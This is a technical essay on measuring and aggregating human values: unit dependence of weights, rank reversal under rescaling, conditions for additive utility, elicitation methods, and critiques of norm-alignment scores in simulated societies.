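If people are asked how many points of timeliness they would give up for one point of civility, their answer gives a weight. Like Ana's weights for cleanliness and free time, it is an exchange rate between units of satisfaction. Rankings and ratings of importance don't provide this rate, because a person can put fairness above speed without specifying a unit of either.

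### Two routes and a litre of fuel

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate their model of individual value systems with a driver choosing between two routes. Route 1 is short but runs through a congested city centre. Route 2 is a motorway trip that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. The routes score −1.8 and −2.1 on efficiency, which depends on time, and −2.0 and −1.2 on sustainability, which depends on fuel. The driver considers efficiency twice as important, so the weights are 2 and 1.

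Route 1: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6

Route 2: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

Route 2 wins because its large gain on the value that matters less to the driver outweighs its small loss on the value that matters more. Lexicographic choice never allows this kind of compensation. The paper warns that such totals need careful interpretation because they depend on the units.

The paper doesn't specify units. If the time scores are in tens of minutes and the fuel scores in litres, route 1 takes 18 minutes and uses 2.0 litres, and route 2 takes 21 minutes and uses 1.2 litres. With weights of 2 for time and 1 for fuel, ten minutes count as much as two litres, so the driver would accept up to five extra minutes to save a litre. Route 2 takes three minutes longer but saves 0.8 litres, which is worth four minutes to him.

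Multiplying every sustainability score by a number k, as a change of fuel unit does, while keeping the weights fixed gives route 1 a score of −3.6 − 2k and route 2 a score of −4.2 − 1.2k. Route 2 then wins only if k is greater than 0.75. Converting litres to US gallons makes k about 0.26, so route 1 wins with −4.13 against −4.52, although the driver, the roads and the fuel are the same as before.

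Suppose a driver's weights are 2 for efficiency, measured in tens of minutes saved, and 1 for sustainability, measured in litres of fuel saved. Multiplying the sustainability scores by a constant k doesn't change the driver's choices if the sustainability weight is divided by k. With fuel in US gallons, that weight becomes about 3.8, nearly twice the weight of efficiency. With time in minutes and fuel in litres, the weights become 0.2 and 1, so sustainability seems five times as important. All three pairs of weights describe a driver who would spend five minutes to save a litre. "Efficiency is twice as important as sustainability" therefore has no definite meaning unless the units are specified.

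The trade-off doesn't depend on the units. Route 2 is better for this driver if he would spend more than 3.75 minutes to save a litre (three minutes divided by 0.8 litres), which one can ask him directly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues carefully state the driver's priorities in terms of their particular time and fuel scores. The danger is in taking a weight from one study, or from a survey that didn't specify units, and multiplying it by satisfaction scores from somewhere else.

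### Rescaling to a common range

Designers often try to remove units by rescaling each value's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. In an extension of the route example that is not in the paper, there are only two routes, and each is best on one value and worst on the other. Route 1 therefore gets 1 for efficiency and 0 for sustainability, and route 2 gets the reverse. With weights of 2/3 for efficiency and 1/3 for sustainability, route 1 wins by 0.67 to 0.33, so the rescaling alone has reversed the original result.

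Suppose we add a third route that takes 30 minutes and uses 2.0 litres. It is no better than the other two on anything, so nobody would take it.

| Route | Time | Fuel | Score among two routes | Score among three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 minutes | 2.0 litres | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 21 minutes | 1.2 litres | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 2.0 litres | – | 0 |

Route 2 now wins by 0.83 to 0.67. Its time score has risen from 0 to 0.75 because its 21 minutes is now compared with a slowest time of 30. Decision analysts call it a rank reversal when adding a third option changes the order of two others that have not themselves changed.

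The cause is a hidden change in the exchange rate between fuel and time. With two routes, the time scale covers three minutes, so a weight of 2/3 on time makes a litre worth about 1.9 minutes. With three routes, it covers twelve minutes, and the same weight makes a litre worth 7.5 minutes. The original two routes tie at 3.75 minutes per litre, so adding the useless third route reverses the driver's preference between them.

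To keep his rate at five minutes a litre, the weights must change with the ranges. Among three routes, the time range is worth twelve minutes to him and the fuel range four, so the weights should be 0.75 and 0.25. Among two routes, the ranges are worth three minutes and four, so the weights should be 0.43 and 0.57. Route 2 scores highest in both cases. *The benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) gives the general correction for satisfaction that rises in a straight line. It multiplies each old weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Here the time weight becomes 0.75 × 3/12, or 0.19, and dividing by the new total of 0.44 gives 0.43.

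A designer can avoid the repeated corrections by choosing a fixed range at the start, wide enough for any option that might come up, and asking people for weights over that range. Adding a bad option then requires no change to the weights. But the weights are valid only for that range, so anyone who later changes the range has to change the weights too.

Osman and d'Inverno face this choice when they turn fairness in the uHelp app into a number. They grade balanced give and take by a ratio of requests and offers, where a ratio of 1 scores 0 and a maximum chosen for each application scores 1. (They print the ratio as requests over offers, which is presumably upside down, since it would reward members who only ask.) Suppose community A has a ratio of 2 and scores 0.5 on sharing work evenly, while community B has 1.4 and 0.9. With their importance numbers of 1 for give and take and 0.5 for sharing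 work, A leads by 0.375 to 0.325 if the maximum is 3, but B leads by 0.275 to 0.25 if it is 5. The maximum therefore affects how much sharing work evenly can make up for a worse balance of favours.

### When trade-offs add up

Fixing the units doesn't guarantee that a person's judgements fit a sum at all. An additive score has the form

v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₘ(xₘ),

where xᵢ is how an option does on value i and vᵢ converts that into satisfaction. This is more flexible than multiplying raw minutes and litres by fixed weights, since vᵢ can be curved. A driver who hardly notices the difference between 18 and 21 minutes but hates going from 40 to 43 can still have an additive score.

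The main requirement for an additive score is preferential independence. A group of values is preferentially independent of the rest if people's preferences among options that differ only within the group don't depend on the levels of the other values. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) distinguishes a mild version from a strict one. In the mild version, each single value is independent of the rest, so more of it is always better. An additive score requires the strict version, mutual preferential independence, which covers every group of values, so the trade-offs between some values never shift with the levels of the others.

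Suppose Carla also cares about her robots' reliability, the share of parcels that arrive. She prefers faster deliveries whether 99% of parcels arrive or 40%, so speed passes the mild test. But she would accept one more near miss a month for deliveries that are ten minutes faster only when 99% arrive, not when 40% do, because speed is worth little to her if most parcels never arrive. Her trade-off between speed and safety therefore depends on reliability, so no additive score over the three values can represent her preferences.

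She could repair this by treating speed and reliability as one value, prompt arrival, and adding safety to that. Generalised additive independence is a systematic form of the same idea. It sums terms that each depend on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. The drawback is that people then have to judge combinations of attributes.

With only two values, there is no third one to disturb the trade-off, and a different condition does the work. Suppose the driver would accept a trip of 20 minutes instead of 15 to cut fuel from 1.0 litre to 0.5. He would also accept 25 minutes instead of 20 to cut it from 1.5 to 1.0. Then he must accept 25 minutes instead of 15 to cut it from 1.5 to 0.5. To see why, write the two judgements as inequalities between sums:

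v₁(20) + v₂(0.5) ≥ v₁(15) + v₂(1.0)

v₁(25) + v₂(1.0) ≥ v₁(20) + v₂(1.5)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves v₁(25) + v₂(0.5) ≥ v₁(15) + v₂(1.5). Measurement theorists call this double cancellation. If the driver refuses the combined trade after accepting both parts, no choice of units, weights or curves will make his preferences additive.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved around 1960 that conditions like these are enough for an additive representation when the options vary continuously. Duncan Luce and John Tukey gave an algebraic proof for two attributes in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964), without assuming continuity. Their proof also requires, roughly, that for any change in one attribute some change in the other can offset it, and that no difference is infinitely large compared with another. Someone who would wait any length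 of time to avoid the smallest rise in near misses breaks the second condition. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019), which uses Debreu's theorem to combine people's interests, points out that separability (another name for this kind of independence) is necessary for an additive representation even without other assumptions.

The theorems also settle how much freedom remains in the numbers. If one set of functions vᵢ represents a person's preferences, another set does so only if it has the form

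vᵢ′ = a·vᵢ + bᵢ,

with a positive a that is the same for every value and a bᵢ that can differ between values. Each value therefore lies on an interval scale with its own free zero, and all of them share a unit. That is exactly what a weighted sum needs, and it comes from trade-offs between whole options. Nobody has to lay litres end to end with minutes or say how important sustainability is.

The theorems don't produce a separate quantity called the weight. If v₁ is written as a weight times a satisfaction function, halving the weight and doubling the function gives the same v₁. The weight becomes definite only after someone picks two reference levels, such as 30 minutes and 18, and assigns them satisfactions of 0 and 1. It then measures the worth of going from 30 minutes to 18 relative to other such steps. This weight does describe the driver, but it doesn't measure how strongly he holds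 efficiency as a guiding principle in life, which is what Schwartz's respondents rate.

Averaging scores over uncertain futures requires a stronger condition than the theorems above do. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) states it in terms of lotteries: the person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same chances on each attribute taken separately. Suppose one coin toss gives an 18-minute trip on 1.2 litres of fuel for heads and a 30-minute trip on 2.0 litres for tails, while another gives 18 minutes on 2.0 litres for heads and 30 minutes on 1.2 litres for tails. Both tosses give an even chance of each time and each amount of fuel, so a person with an additive utility must be indifferent between them. Someone who dreads a trip that is both slow and heavy on fuel would prefer the second toss, and she may do so even if all her judgements about outcomes that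 involve no risk fit a sum.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a weighted sum with positive weights and acknowledge that this assumption is strict. It limits the value systems that agents can have and excludes anyone who wants less of a value. They justify it partly by saying that it makes the calculations easier, which is not evidence that people's judgements are additive. Each test of double cancellation needs only three comparisons, so researchers who already ask people to compare routes could run it with little extra effort.

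### Asking for weights that fit the units

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains why additive models are so popular in practice. An interviewer can learn the satisfaction function for each attribute by asking about that attribute alone, which matters because people struggle to consider more than five or six attributes at once. Only the scaling constants, which calibrate the attributes against each other, require questions about more than one attribute.

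Swing weighting gets the weights by asking about improvements. The interviewer describes a route that is worst on both values, at 30 minutes and 2.0 litres, and asks the driver whether he would first improve the time to 18 minutes or the fuel to 1.2 litres. He picks time, and that swing gets 100 points. The interviewer then asks how good the fuel swing is by comparison. If the driver says it is a third as good, it gets 33 points, and the weights come to about 0.75 and 0.25.

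A trade-off question is another way to find the weights. The interviewer offers an 18-minute trip on 2.0 litres and asks how long a trip on 1.2 litres could take and still be just as good. If the driver answers 22 minutes, the fuel swing is worth four of the twelve minutes in the time swing, and if every minute counts equally, the weights are again 0.75 and 0.25. The interviewer can check a person's answers by using both methods.

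Asking directly how important each attribute is does much worse. According to Parnell and Trainor (2009), who developed a matrix for assigning swing weights in engineering decisions, weights depend on both an attribute's importance and its range of variation, but many analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics use importance alone. Experimenters can test whether people adjust weights for range as the theory predicts. If an attribute's range doubles and satisfaction rises linearly with the attribute, its weight relative to the others should double.

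Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested that prediction in two experiments with direct importance ratings, swing weights and trade-off questions. The directly rated weights did not respond to the range. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little, both when the researchers asked for ratios of importance and when they inferred weights from overall judgements by regression. The error was smaller with regression. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* added the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare criteria in pairs and say how many times more important one is. Weights from this method and direct ratio weights responded significantly less to the range than swing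 weights and trade-off weights did.

One defence of direct ratings is that people who rate importance already have a plausible range in mind and refuse to change their weights after relatively spurious changes to the options, as Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*. If so, someone who calls safety very important is thinking of the accidents that delivery robots could realistically cause, and she is right to ignore an interviewer who adds an absurd option. The weights would then be usable if a designer could find out which range she had in mind. But von Nitzsch and Weber did not find weights based on such an intuitive range to be better than weights collected over other ranges, so the defence is hard to rely on.

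Swing and trade-off questions don't always produce the same weights. In Fischer's experiments, people gave the most important attribute more weight in trade-off judgements than in swing weights or direct ratings. Nothing in the mathematics explains the gap, so the way of asking must have changed people's answers. When both methods are used, it is probably best to treat the two results as the ends of a range and check whether the winning option changes between them. In the town with the litter problem, the council could ask Ana whether she would rather see the pavement go from its filthiest to its cleanest under the possible rules, or get back all the free time that the strictest rule would take from her. Her answer would be more useful for the calculation than any rating of cleanliness from 1 to 7.

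### Products, minimums and interactions

Other ways of combining values need different information from the data than a sum does. The weighted product raises each number to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A lower product is better here because less time and less fuel are both better. With weights of 2 for time and 1 for fuel, route 1 gets 1.8² × 2.0 = 6.48 and route 2 gets 2.1² × 1.2 = 5.29, so route 2 wins. Changing litres to gallons multiplies both products by the same number, so it can't alter the order. The meaning of the weights doesn't depend on units either, since cutting the time by 1% always makes up for using about 2% more fuel.

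With a product, the zero point matters instead. Suppose the first ten minutes of both trips are the same, and the clock starts after them. In tens of minutes, the times are now 0.8 and 1.1, and the products are 1.28 and 1.45, so route 1 wins. This change would not affect the ranking by weighted sum, since both totals rise by the same amount. The product therefore needs ratio scales and positive numbers. Satisfaction scores from −1 to 1 are unsuitable, because a norm that scores −0.5 on each of two equally weighted values would get a positive product.

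Sums and products differ less than they seem to, because a product ranks options the same way as a sum of logarithms. Luce and Narens (1983) observe that products represent many combined quantities in physics, and that taking logarithms turns such a representation into an equally satisfactory sum. A person whose trade-offs are constant in percentages fits the product, and one who always gives up the same number of minutes for a litre fits the plain weighted sum. Both are additive in the sense of the theorems, and only the person's trade-offs can determine which description is right.

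Taking the minimum judges each option by its least satisfied value. On the original scores, route 1 gets −2.0 and route 2 gets −2.1, so route 1 wins. If the fuel scores are multiplied by 1.1, route 1 drops to −2.2 and route 2 wins. The minimum doesn't depend on the distances between scores, so applying the same order-preserving recoding to every value doesn't change which option wins. But it does require people to compare levels across values, for example by judging that a 21-minute trip fails efficiency more badly than using two litres of fuel fails sustainability. Descriptive labels such as "unacceptable" and "tolerable" can make this comparison possible if people apply them in the same way to every value.

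The minimum depends only on the least satisfied value, and the sum does not account for balance. The Choquet integral lies between them. It assigns a weight to each value and to each combination of values. Suppose an option satisfies two values at 0.9 and 0.3, and each value has a weight of 0.3 by itself, while the pair has a weight of 1. Both values reach 0.3, so that amount gets the pair's weight. Only one value reaches the remaining 0.6, so that amount gets the single value's weight. The score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. An option that satisfies both values at 0.6 scores 0.6, whereas an equally weighted sum would rate the two options the same. With two values, the Choquet integral equals a weighted sum if the separate weights add up to 1, and the minimum if they are both 0.

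This flexibility makes the score harder to specify and test. Ten values require 1,022 weights, one for each combination except the empty set and the full list. The calculation also depends on which value is better satisfied at each point, so both levels and units must be comparable across values. With an additive score, two cuts in travel time that each offset the same near miss are worth the same, and they remain equal when compared against fuel instead. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) shows that, for the Choquet integral, this consistency has to hold only when the options being compared lie within certain regions. An experimenter who finds a violation of additivity must therefore identify those regions before she can say whether the Choquet integral explains it.

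| Method | Needed within each value | Needed between values |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic choice | Order | A ranking with absolute priority |
| Minimum | Order | Comparable levels |
| Weighted sum | Interval scale | A common unit, supplied by the weights |
| Weighted product | Ratio scale, positive numbers | A rate between percentage changes |
| Choquet integral | Interval scale | Comparable levels and units, and a weight for each combination |

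### Averaging up a taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno also combine numbers before considering any outcome. In their taxonomy, the importance of each broad value must be an aggregate of the importance of the narrower values beneath it. They want the aggregate not to depend on the order of the narrower values, to equal their importance when they all have the same importance, and never to fall when the importance of one of them rises. From these conditions they conclude that the aggregate must be some kind of average, lying between the smallest and the largest number. Their implementation uses the simple mean.

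The minimum, the maximum, and the median of an odd number of values also have all three features, so the features don't single out the mean. These statistics need only an order, whereas an order-preserving recoding can reverse a comparison of means, as it did with Carla's answers. This matters because Osman and d'Inverno allow importance numbers that come from an order.

They point to Schwartz as a precedent, because he also scores a broad type of value by averaging the ratings of the items within it. For his purpose the mean makes sense. Some types have more survey items than others, and a sum would favour the types with longer lists. A weight in a sum behaves differently. If two properties of fairness each have a weight of 0.6, then

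0.6s₁ + 0.6s₂ = 1.2 × (s₁ + s₂)/2,

so fairness as a whole has a weight of 1.2. The weight of a branch is the sum of the weights below it, and the mean gives 0.6.

A weighted sum can give more weight to a less important value if that value has more properties. If someone sets the importance of a broad value and leaves its parts blank, the algorithm gives each part the same number as the whole. Suppose fairness has an importance of 0.6 and two properties, and privacy has 0.9 and one property. The properties get 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the paper's alignment formula, a community that fully satisfies fairness and scores 0 on privacy gets 1.2/3 = 0.4, and one that does the reverse gets 0.9/3 = 0.3. The first community scores higher, although privacy is more important, because an engineer wrote two properties for fairness and only one for privacy. Splitting the 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.3 would fix this,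 but it would break the coherence rule because the parts would no longer average 0.6.

The handling of zero causes a smaller problem. For the community that supports older people, Osman and d'Inverno set both properties of balanced give and take to 0, because they are irrelevant there, and set the even division of work to 0.9. They write that the nodes above inherit the 0.9, which follows if the irrelevant branch is removed before averaging. But their stated procedure averages over the whole taxonomy and removes branches only to make the picture clearer, which would give fairness 0.45. The procedure uses zero both for properties that do not apply and for properties the community is indifferent to, and only the second kind should be averaged. The alignment score uses only the properties, so the difference would instead affect comparisons of how much two communities care about fairness, and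 calculations that pass the upper numbers down again.

### Values without an exchange rate

A deeper objection is that some pairs of values have no exchange rate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual practice of describing human values by a utility function, partly because it neglects the possibility that values are incommensurable. If each option has a single total, it must be better than, worse than or exactly equal to any other. The objection is that people's considered judgements don't always fit those three verdicts.

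The standard argument uses a small improvement. Suppose a doctor compares two hospital protocols, one that gives patients more say over their treatment and one that prevents more harm. After careful thought, she judges that neither is better. Someone then improves the first protocol slightly by giving patients an extra hour to decide. She agrees that this is an improvement but still judges that neither protocol is better than the other. If the two had been exactly equal, the improvement would have made the first protocol better. So they were not equal, and no pair of totals can represent her view.

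Some philosophers conclude that the two options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that they can instead be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. Mozart is clearly more creative than some terrible sculptor. She then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading up to Michelangelo. Chang claims that one small improvement can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Critics reject the claim about small improvements because, in long chains of small steps, people often can't say where a word stops applying.

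One reply to the small improvement is that the doctor doesn't know her own rate of exchange. There is a fact about which protocol is better, but her estimate of it is rough, and an extra hour is too small a gain to overcome her uncertainty. This would explain her answers without any new relation. But it assumes a precise fact that no evidence from her has revealed, and if repeated careful questions never narrow her answers, the assumption adds nothing to the explanation. The philosopher John Broome has proposed instead that "better than" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that one protocol is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

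A more practical reply is that people trade such values all the time. Every hospital that sets a length for consultations has weighed patients' say in their treatment against something else, so its choice implies a rate. But the choice only sets a limit on that rate. A driver who took route 2 has shown that he would give up at least 3.75 minutes to save a litre on that occasion, and he might pick route 1 tomorrow without thinking that he had made a mistake either time.

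Designers can accommodate much of the objection by replacing the single rate with a range and calling one option better only if it wins at every rate in the range. Suppose the driver would certainly spend three extra minutes to save a litre and certainly not more than five. The two routes tie at 3.75 minutes per litre, which lies inside the range, so neither is better. If route 2 took half a minute less, the tie would move to about 3.1, still inside the range, so neither would be better, as with the doctor. If it took a whole minute less, the tie would move to 2.5, and route 2 would win at every rate he might accept. A range fits ignorance, vagueness and incomparability equally well, so a designer can use it without settling the philosophical dispute. It does not capture everything in Chang's view, since she holds that options on a par are comparable and that a person may resolve such a choice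 by committing to one of them.

Current learning methods do not allow for such a range. The rankings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn must compare every pair of options, and they treat ties as exact. Their work on societies allows only the answers better, worse and equal, so a doctor who could not rank two protocols would have to call them equal or pick one. If she called them equal, training would push their totals towards each other, and the fitted weights would imply a precise trade-off between autonomy and harm that she had declined to give. Asking her again after slightly improving one protocol would show whether she had meant a tie.

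## Averages and expectations over possible futures

A doctor who can rank two hospital protocols still has to choose one before she knows how it will turn out. The same protocol can lead to a good month on one ward and a bad month on another, and a norm for a town or a group of software agents can lead to many more futures. Researchers usually score the possible futures and take an average. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, researchers often use functions for how far a norm promotes a value but typically overlook the mathematics behind them, with the exception of a 2019 workshop paper by Sierra and colleagues. Later work on scoring norms builds on that paper.

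### Two ways to take the average

The number that Sierra and colleagues give each transition, a single step from one state to the next, is the agent's preference for the new state over the old one, and 0 means indifference. The degree of alignment of a norm with a value is then

(sum of the preferences over all transitions of all paths) / (total number of transitions in those paths),

where the paths are those of the world that the norm creates. For a sample of x paths with l steps each, they divide the sum by x × l. They also define the relative alignment of two norms as the degree of alignment of one minus that of the other.

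In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr average within each path first and then average the results over the paths. Averaging in this order, rather than over all steps at once, can change the sign of the score. Suppose a norm allows two futures, one with a single step of +1 and one with four steps of −0.3. Averaging within each path first gives (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35, while averaging all five steps together gives (1 − 1.2)/5 = −0.04.

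All steps together: (1 − 4 × 0.3) / 5 = −0.04

Within each path first: (1 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.35

Sierra and colleagues describe positive numbers as alignment and negative ones as misalignment, so the norm is slightly misaligned by their formula and clearly aligned if we average within each path first. Their formula gives every step the same weight, so the long future, with four steps, counts four times as much as the short one, with one step. Averaging within paths gives both futures the same weight. The formulas agree when all paths have the same length, as in the sampling version, but then the designer has to decide what happens in a future that ends early. If she pads the short future with three steps in which nothing changes, both formulas give −0.025.

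Both formulas also depend on how finely the modeller divides time. If she splits each step of −0.3 into two steps of −0.15, the same two futures score −0.02 when all steps are averaged together and 0.43 when each path is averaged first.

### What the number for a single step must record

The average also depends on what the step numbers mean. In the table below, two norms each lead to a single future of three steps. The second row replaces every number with its cube root.

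| | Steps under norm A | Mean | Steps under norm B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.9, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cube roots | 0.97, −0.67, −0.67 | −0.12 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.37 |

Taking cube roots keeps the numbers between −1 and 1 and in the same order, and leaves zero and the signs unchanged. An agent who has told us only which steps are improvements, and which of any two steps she prefers, has given us no reason to choose one row over the other. Yet moving from the first row to the second changes norm A from aligned and ahead to misaligned and behind.

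To use the mean, we need to know how the steps compare in size, for example that one step of 0.9 exactly makes up for three steps of −0.3. We can then rescale the numbers only by multiplying them all by the same positive constant, so they form a ratio scale. Adding a constant to every step would not change which norm has the higher mean, but it could change the sign of a mean, so claims about misalignment also need a fixed zero. The zero is easy to fix because it already stands for indifference, but the relative sizes are harder to establish.

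One way to get preferences on a ratio scale is to measure the satisfaction of states on an interval scale and subtract. An interval scale has an arbitrary zero, but it cancels in the subtraction, so the differences form a ratio scale. If u(s) is the satisfaction of state s, the preference for a step from s to s′ is u(s′) − u(s).

### When the route makes no difference

If every step number is a difference of this kind, the sum along a path collapses:

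[u(s₁) − u(s₀)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(sₙ) − u(sₙ₋₁)] = u(sₙ) − u(s₀).

The states in between cancel, and only the first and last states affect the total. Two of the scores that Sierra and colleagues use in their prisoner's dilemma show the difference between sums that collapse and sums that don't. In each game, both players get 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 9 and leaves the other with 0. A state records the winnings so far, x for the player whose values count and y for the opponent. The strict equality score for a step is

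|x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′),

which is the fall in the gap between the players as a share of the larger total. It is a difference between two state scores, so it collapses. The score for personal gain is

(x′ − x) / max(x′, x),

which does not collapse. Suppose both players have 6, and the first player defects in the next two games. The opponent defects in one of them and cooperates in the other.

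| Opponent's moves | Player's winnings | Equality scores | Total | Personal-gain scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, then cooperates | 6, 9, 18 | 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cooperates, then defects | 6, 15, 18 | −0.6, 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.60, 0.17 | 0.77 |

The winnings end at 18 to 9 in both rows. The equality total is also the same, but the personal-gain total is higher if the big win comes last. Going from 6 to 18 in one step would score only 0.67. A player who cares only about how much money he has would see no difference between the three paths.

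We can remove the effect by replacing each personal-gain score p with −ln(1 − p), which equals ln(x′/x). Both totals and the direct step then equal ln 3, or about 1.10. The new scores also keep the same order, sign and zero, but they can be 1 or more. Ranking single steps therefore doesn't tell us whether the route matters. To find out, we would have to ask the player whether going from 6 to 9 and then to 18 is worth as much as going directly from 6 to 18.

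The range from −1 to 1 is also too narrow for some sums of ratings. If an agent rates two successive improvements at 0.6 each and the ratings are additive, the whole improvement is worth 1.2, which the scale does not allow.

Sierra and colleagues suggest refinements for future work, such as taking account of whether progress is steady or giving more weight to states in the distant future. With either change, the score would depend on the path between the first and last states. If the second of two steps counts double, a rise of 0.5 followed by a fall of 0.5 scores −0.5, and the reverse order scores 0.5, although both end where they began. Some people may prefer the second history, but a designer who wants the measure to reflect this needs evidence about how people rank whole histories as well as states.

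### Three taxes in the prisoner's dilemma

The experiment compares no tax, a flat tax of one third of winnings, and a rising tax. The rising tax takes nothing from winnings of 3, takes 3 from winnings of 6, and takes 5 from winnings of 9.

| Tax | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 each | 3 each | 9 and 0 |
| Rising | 3 each | 3 each | 4 and 0 |
| Flat | 4 each | 2 each | 6 and 0 |

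Under the rising tax, two cooperators earn no more than two defectors. Real players might respond to that, but the simulated ones can't, because they either always make the same move or choose at random. The experiment therefore shows only how the taxes redistribute winnings, not how they change behaviour.

Besides strict equality and personal gain, the agent may use two moderate scores. The first multiplies the player's proportional gain by how equal the new totals are. The second is half the player's proportional gain minus half the opponent's. The paper describes the second as favouring personal gain "only if equality is not lower", but the formula can also reward gains that reduce equality. For example, moving from 10 each to 20 against 10 scores 0.25.

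The paper reports which tax comes out ahead, without the sizes of the differences.

| Score | Player always cooperates, opponent random | Player random, opponent always defects | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Rising tax best, others tie | Rising tax best, others tie | All tie |
| Own gain times equality | All tie | Rising tax best, others tie | All tie |
| Own gain minus opponent's | All tie | Rising tax best, others tie | All tie |
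| Personal gain | No tax, then flat, then rising | No tax and rising tie, flat worst | All tie |

The best norm depends on what the agent means by equality, but the differences in score are small. The total for strict equality simplifies to the initial gap minus the final gap, so we can calculate the scores. If both players start with nothing and one always cooperates against a random opponent, the average final gap is 0.59 without tax and 0.56 under the rising tax. Dividing the totals by ten games gives degrees of alignment of −0.059 and −0.056. The rising tax scores about 0.003 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, but its score is still negative, so by the paper's convention even the best norm is misaligned with equality.

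Some of the entries are hard to reconcile with the formulas. All four scores use only proportions, so if the players start with nothing, a flat tax must tie with no tax. All three rules must also tie on personal gain for a player who always cooperates, because he gets either nothing or a fixed amount each time (6, 4 or 3, depending on the rule). The paper instead ranks the rules in the order of those amounts, as we would expect if the players already had some money. It doesn't give their starting balance. If a starting balance explains this, the ranking depends partly on something unrelated to anyone's values.

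The tie when both players choose at random is also puzzling. The paper's explanation is that random play leads to an egalitarian society, and none of the taxes makes it less equal. This is true of the players' average winnings, but the formula averages the gap in each sampled future, and in most of those futures one player is ahead. If the players start equal, the rising tax never leaves a larger proportional gap than no tax does, whatever the sequence of games. If they start with nothing, the average final gap is about 0.23 under the rising tax and 0.28 without tax, a larger difference between the two than when one player always cooperates. The rising tax should therefore have won here as well.

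### A score of zero for staying safe

*Measuring Value Alignment* illustrates its formula with a self-driving car that can be in one of three states: safe, unsafe or in an accident. Going from safe to unsafe counts as −0.2 for the value of safety, and going from unsafe to an accident as −0.4. The norm "always drive slow" keeps the car safe at every step, so its degree of alignment is 0. The norm "drive fast when safe" allows four paths and scores about −0.22. The paper doesn't list the paths, but one set that fits is staying safe, going from safe to unsafe, going from unsafe to an accident, and going from safe to unsafe to an accident. The average changes per step on these paths are 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.3, with a mean of −0.225.

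The slow norm rightly scores higher. But it scores only 0, the boundary between aligned and misaligned, even though it keeps everyone safe all the time. A norm that kept every car permanently unsafe would also score 0, because the formula measures change. For the same reason, no rule can get a positive cleanliness score in a town whose pavements are already spotless. This doesn't matter when a council compares two rules for the same town, because both start from the same point, but it misleads anyone who reads a single score by itself or compares scores between towns.

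Another problem with averaging over steps is that an accident counts for less the longer the designer follows the car. A drive that goes from safe to an accident loses 0.6 in total, and nothing changes afterwards. The average is −0.06 over ten steps and −0.006 over a hundred, so it approaches the score for safe driving.

The example also includes probabilities, but the formula doesn't use them because the paper assumes for simplicity that all paths are equally likely. Driving fast leads from safe to unsafe with a probability of 0.8, and from unsafe to an accident with a probability of 0.6. Driving slowly keeps the car safe with a probability of only 0.9, so the slow norm would probably score below 0 if the formula used the probabilities. The paper also gives two sign conventions. In one passage, a positive number means the agent prefers the earlier state, which would reverse the result for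 the two norms.

### Scoring the final state

Later work mostly avoids these problems by scoring the state a society ends up in. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, simulate 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade tax. Each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, the agents pay tax according to their wealth group, the money collected grows by 5%, and the authorities pay it back out. A search algorithm adjusts the tax rates, the share each group gets back, the chance of catching evaders and the fine.

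The authors score equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1. They score fairness as 2q − 1, where q is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of the population. They average each score over 500 simulated futures of ten steps. The best norms they found scored 0.95 for equality and 0.93 for fairness. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, turn this into a general definition, in which the alignment of a set of norms with a value is

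E[f(final state)],

the expected value of a function f that scores how well a state satisfies the value. Because the futures come from simulating the agents, a likely future turns up more often in the sample and counts for more.

Zero now has a different meaning. Wealth spread evenly between 0 and 100 has a Gini index of about 1/3, so a society that did nothing would score about 0.33 for equality. It would score about −0.6 for fairness, because about a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest fifth. The norms that are best for equality score −0.28 for fairness, and the paper concludes that the two values are "very incompatible" under those norms. But −0.28 means that 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth, compared with 20% at the start, so the taxes made the society fairer by the paper's own definition. The score is negative only because zero is set at the point where half the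 evaders are in the poorest fifth.

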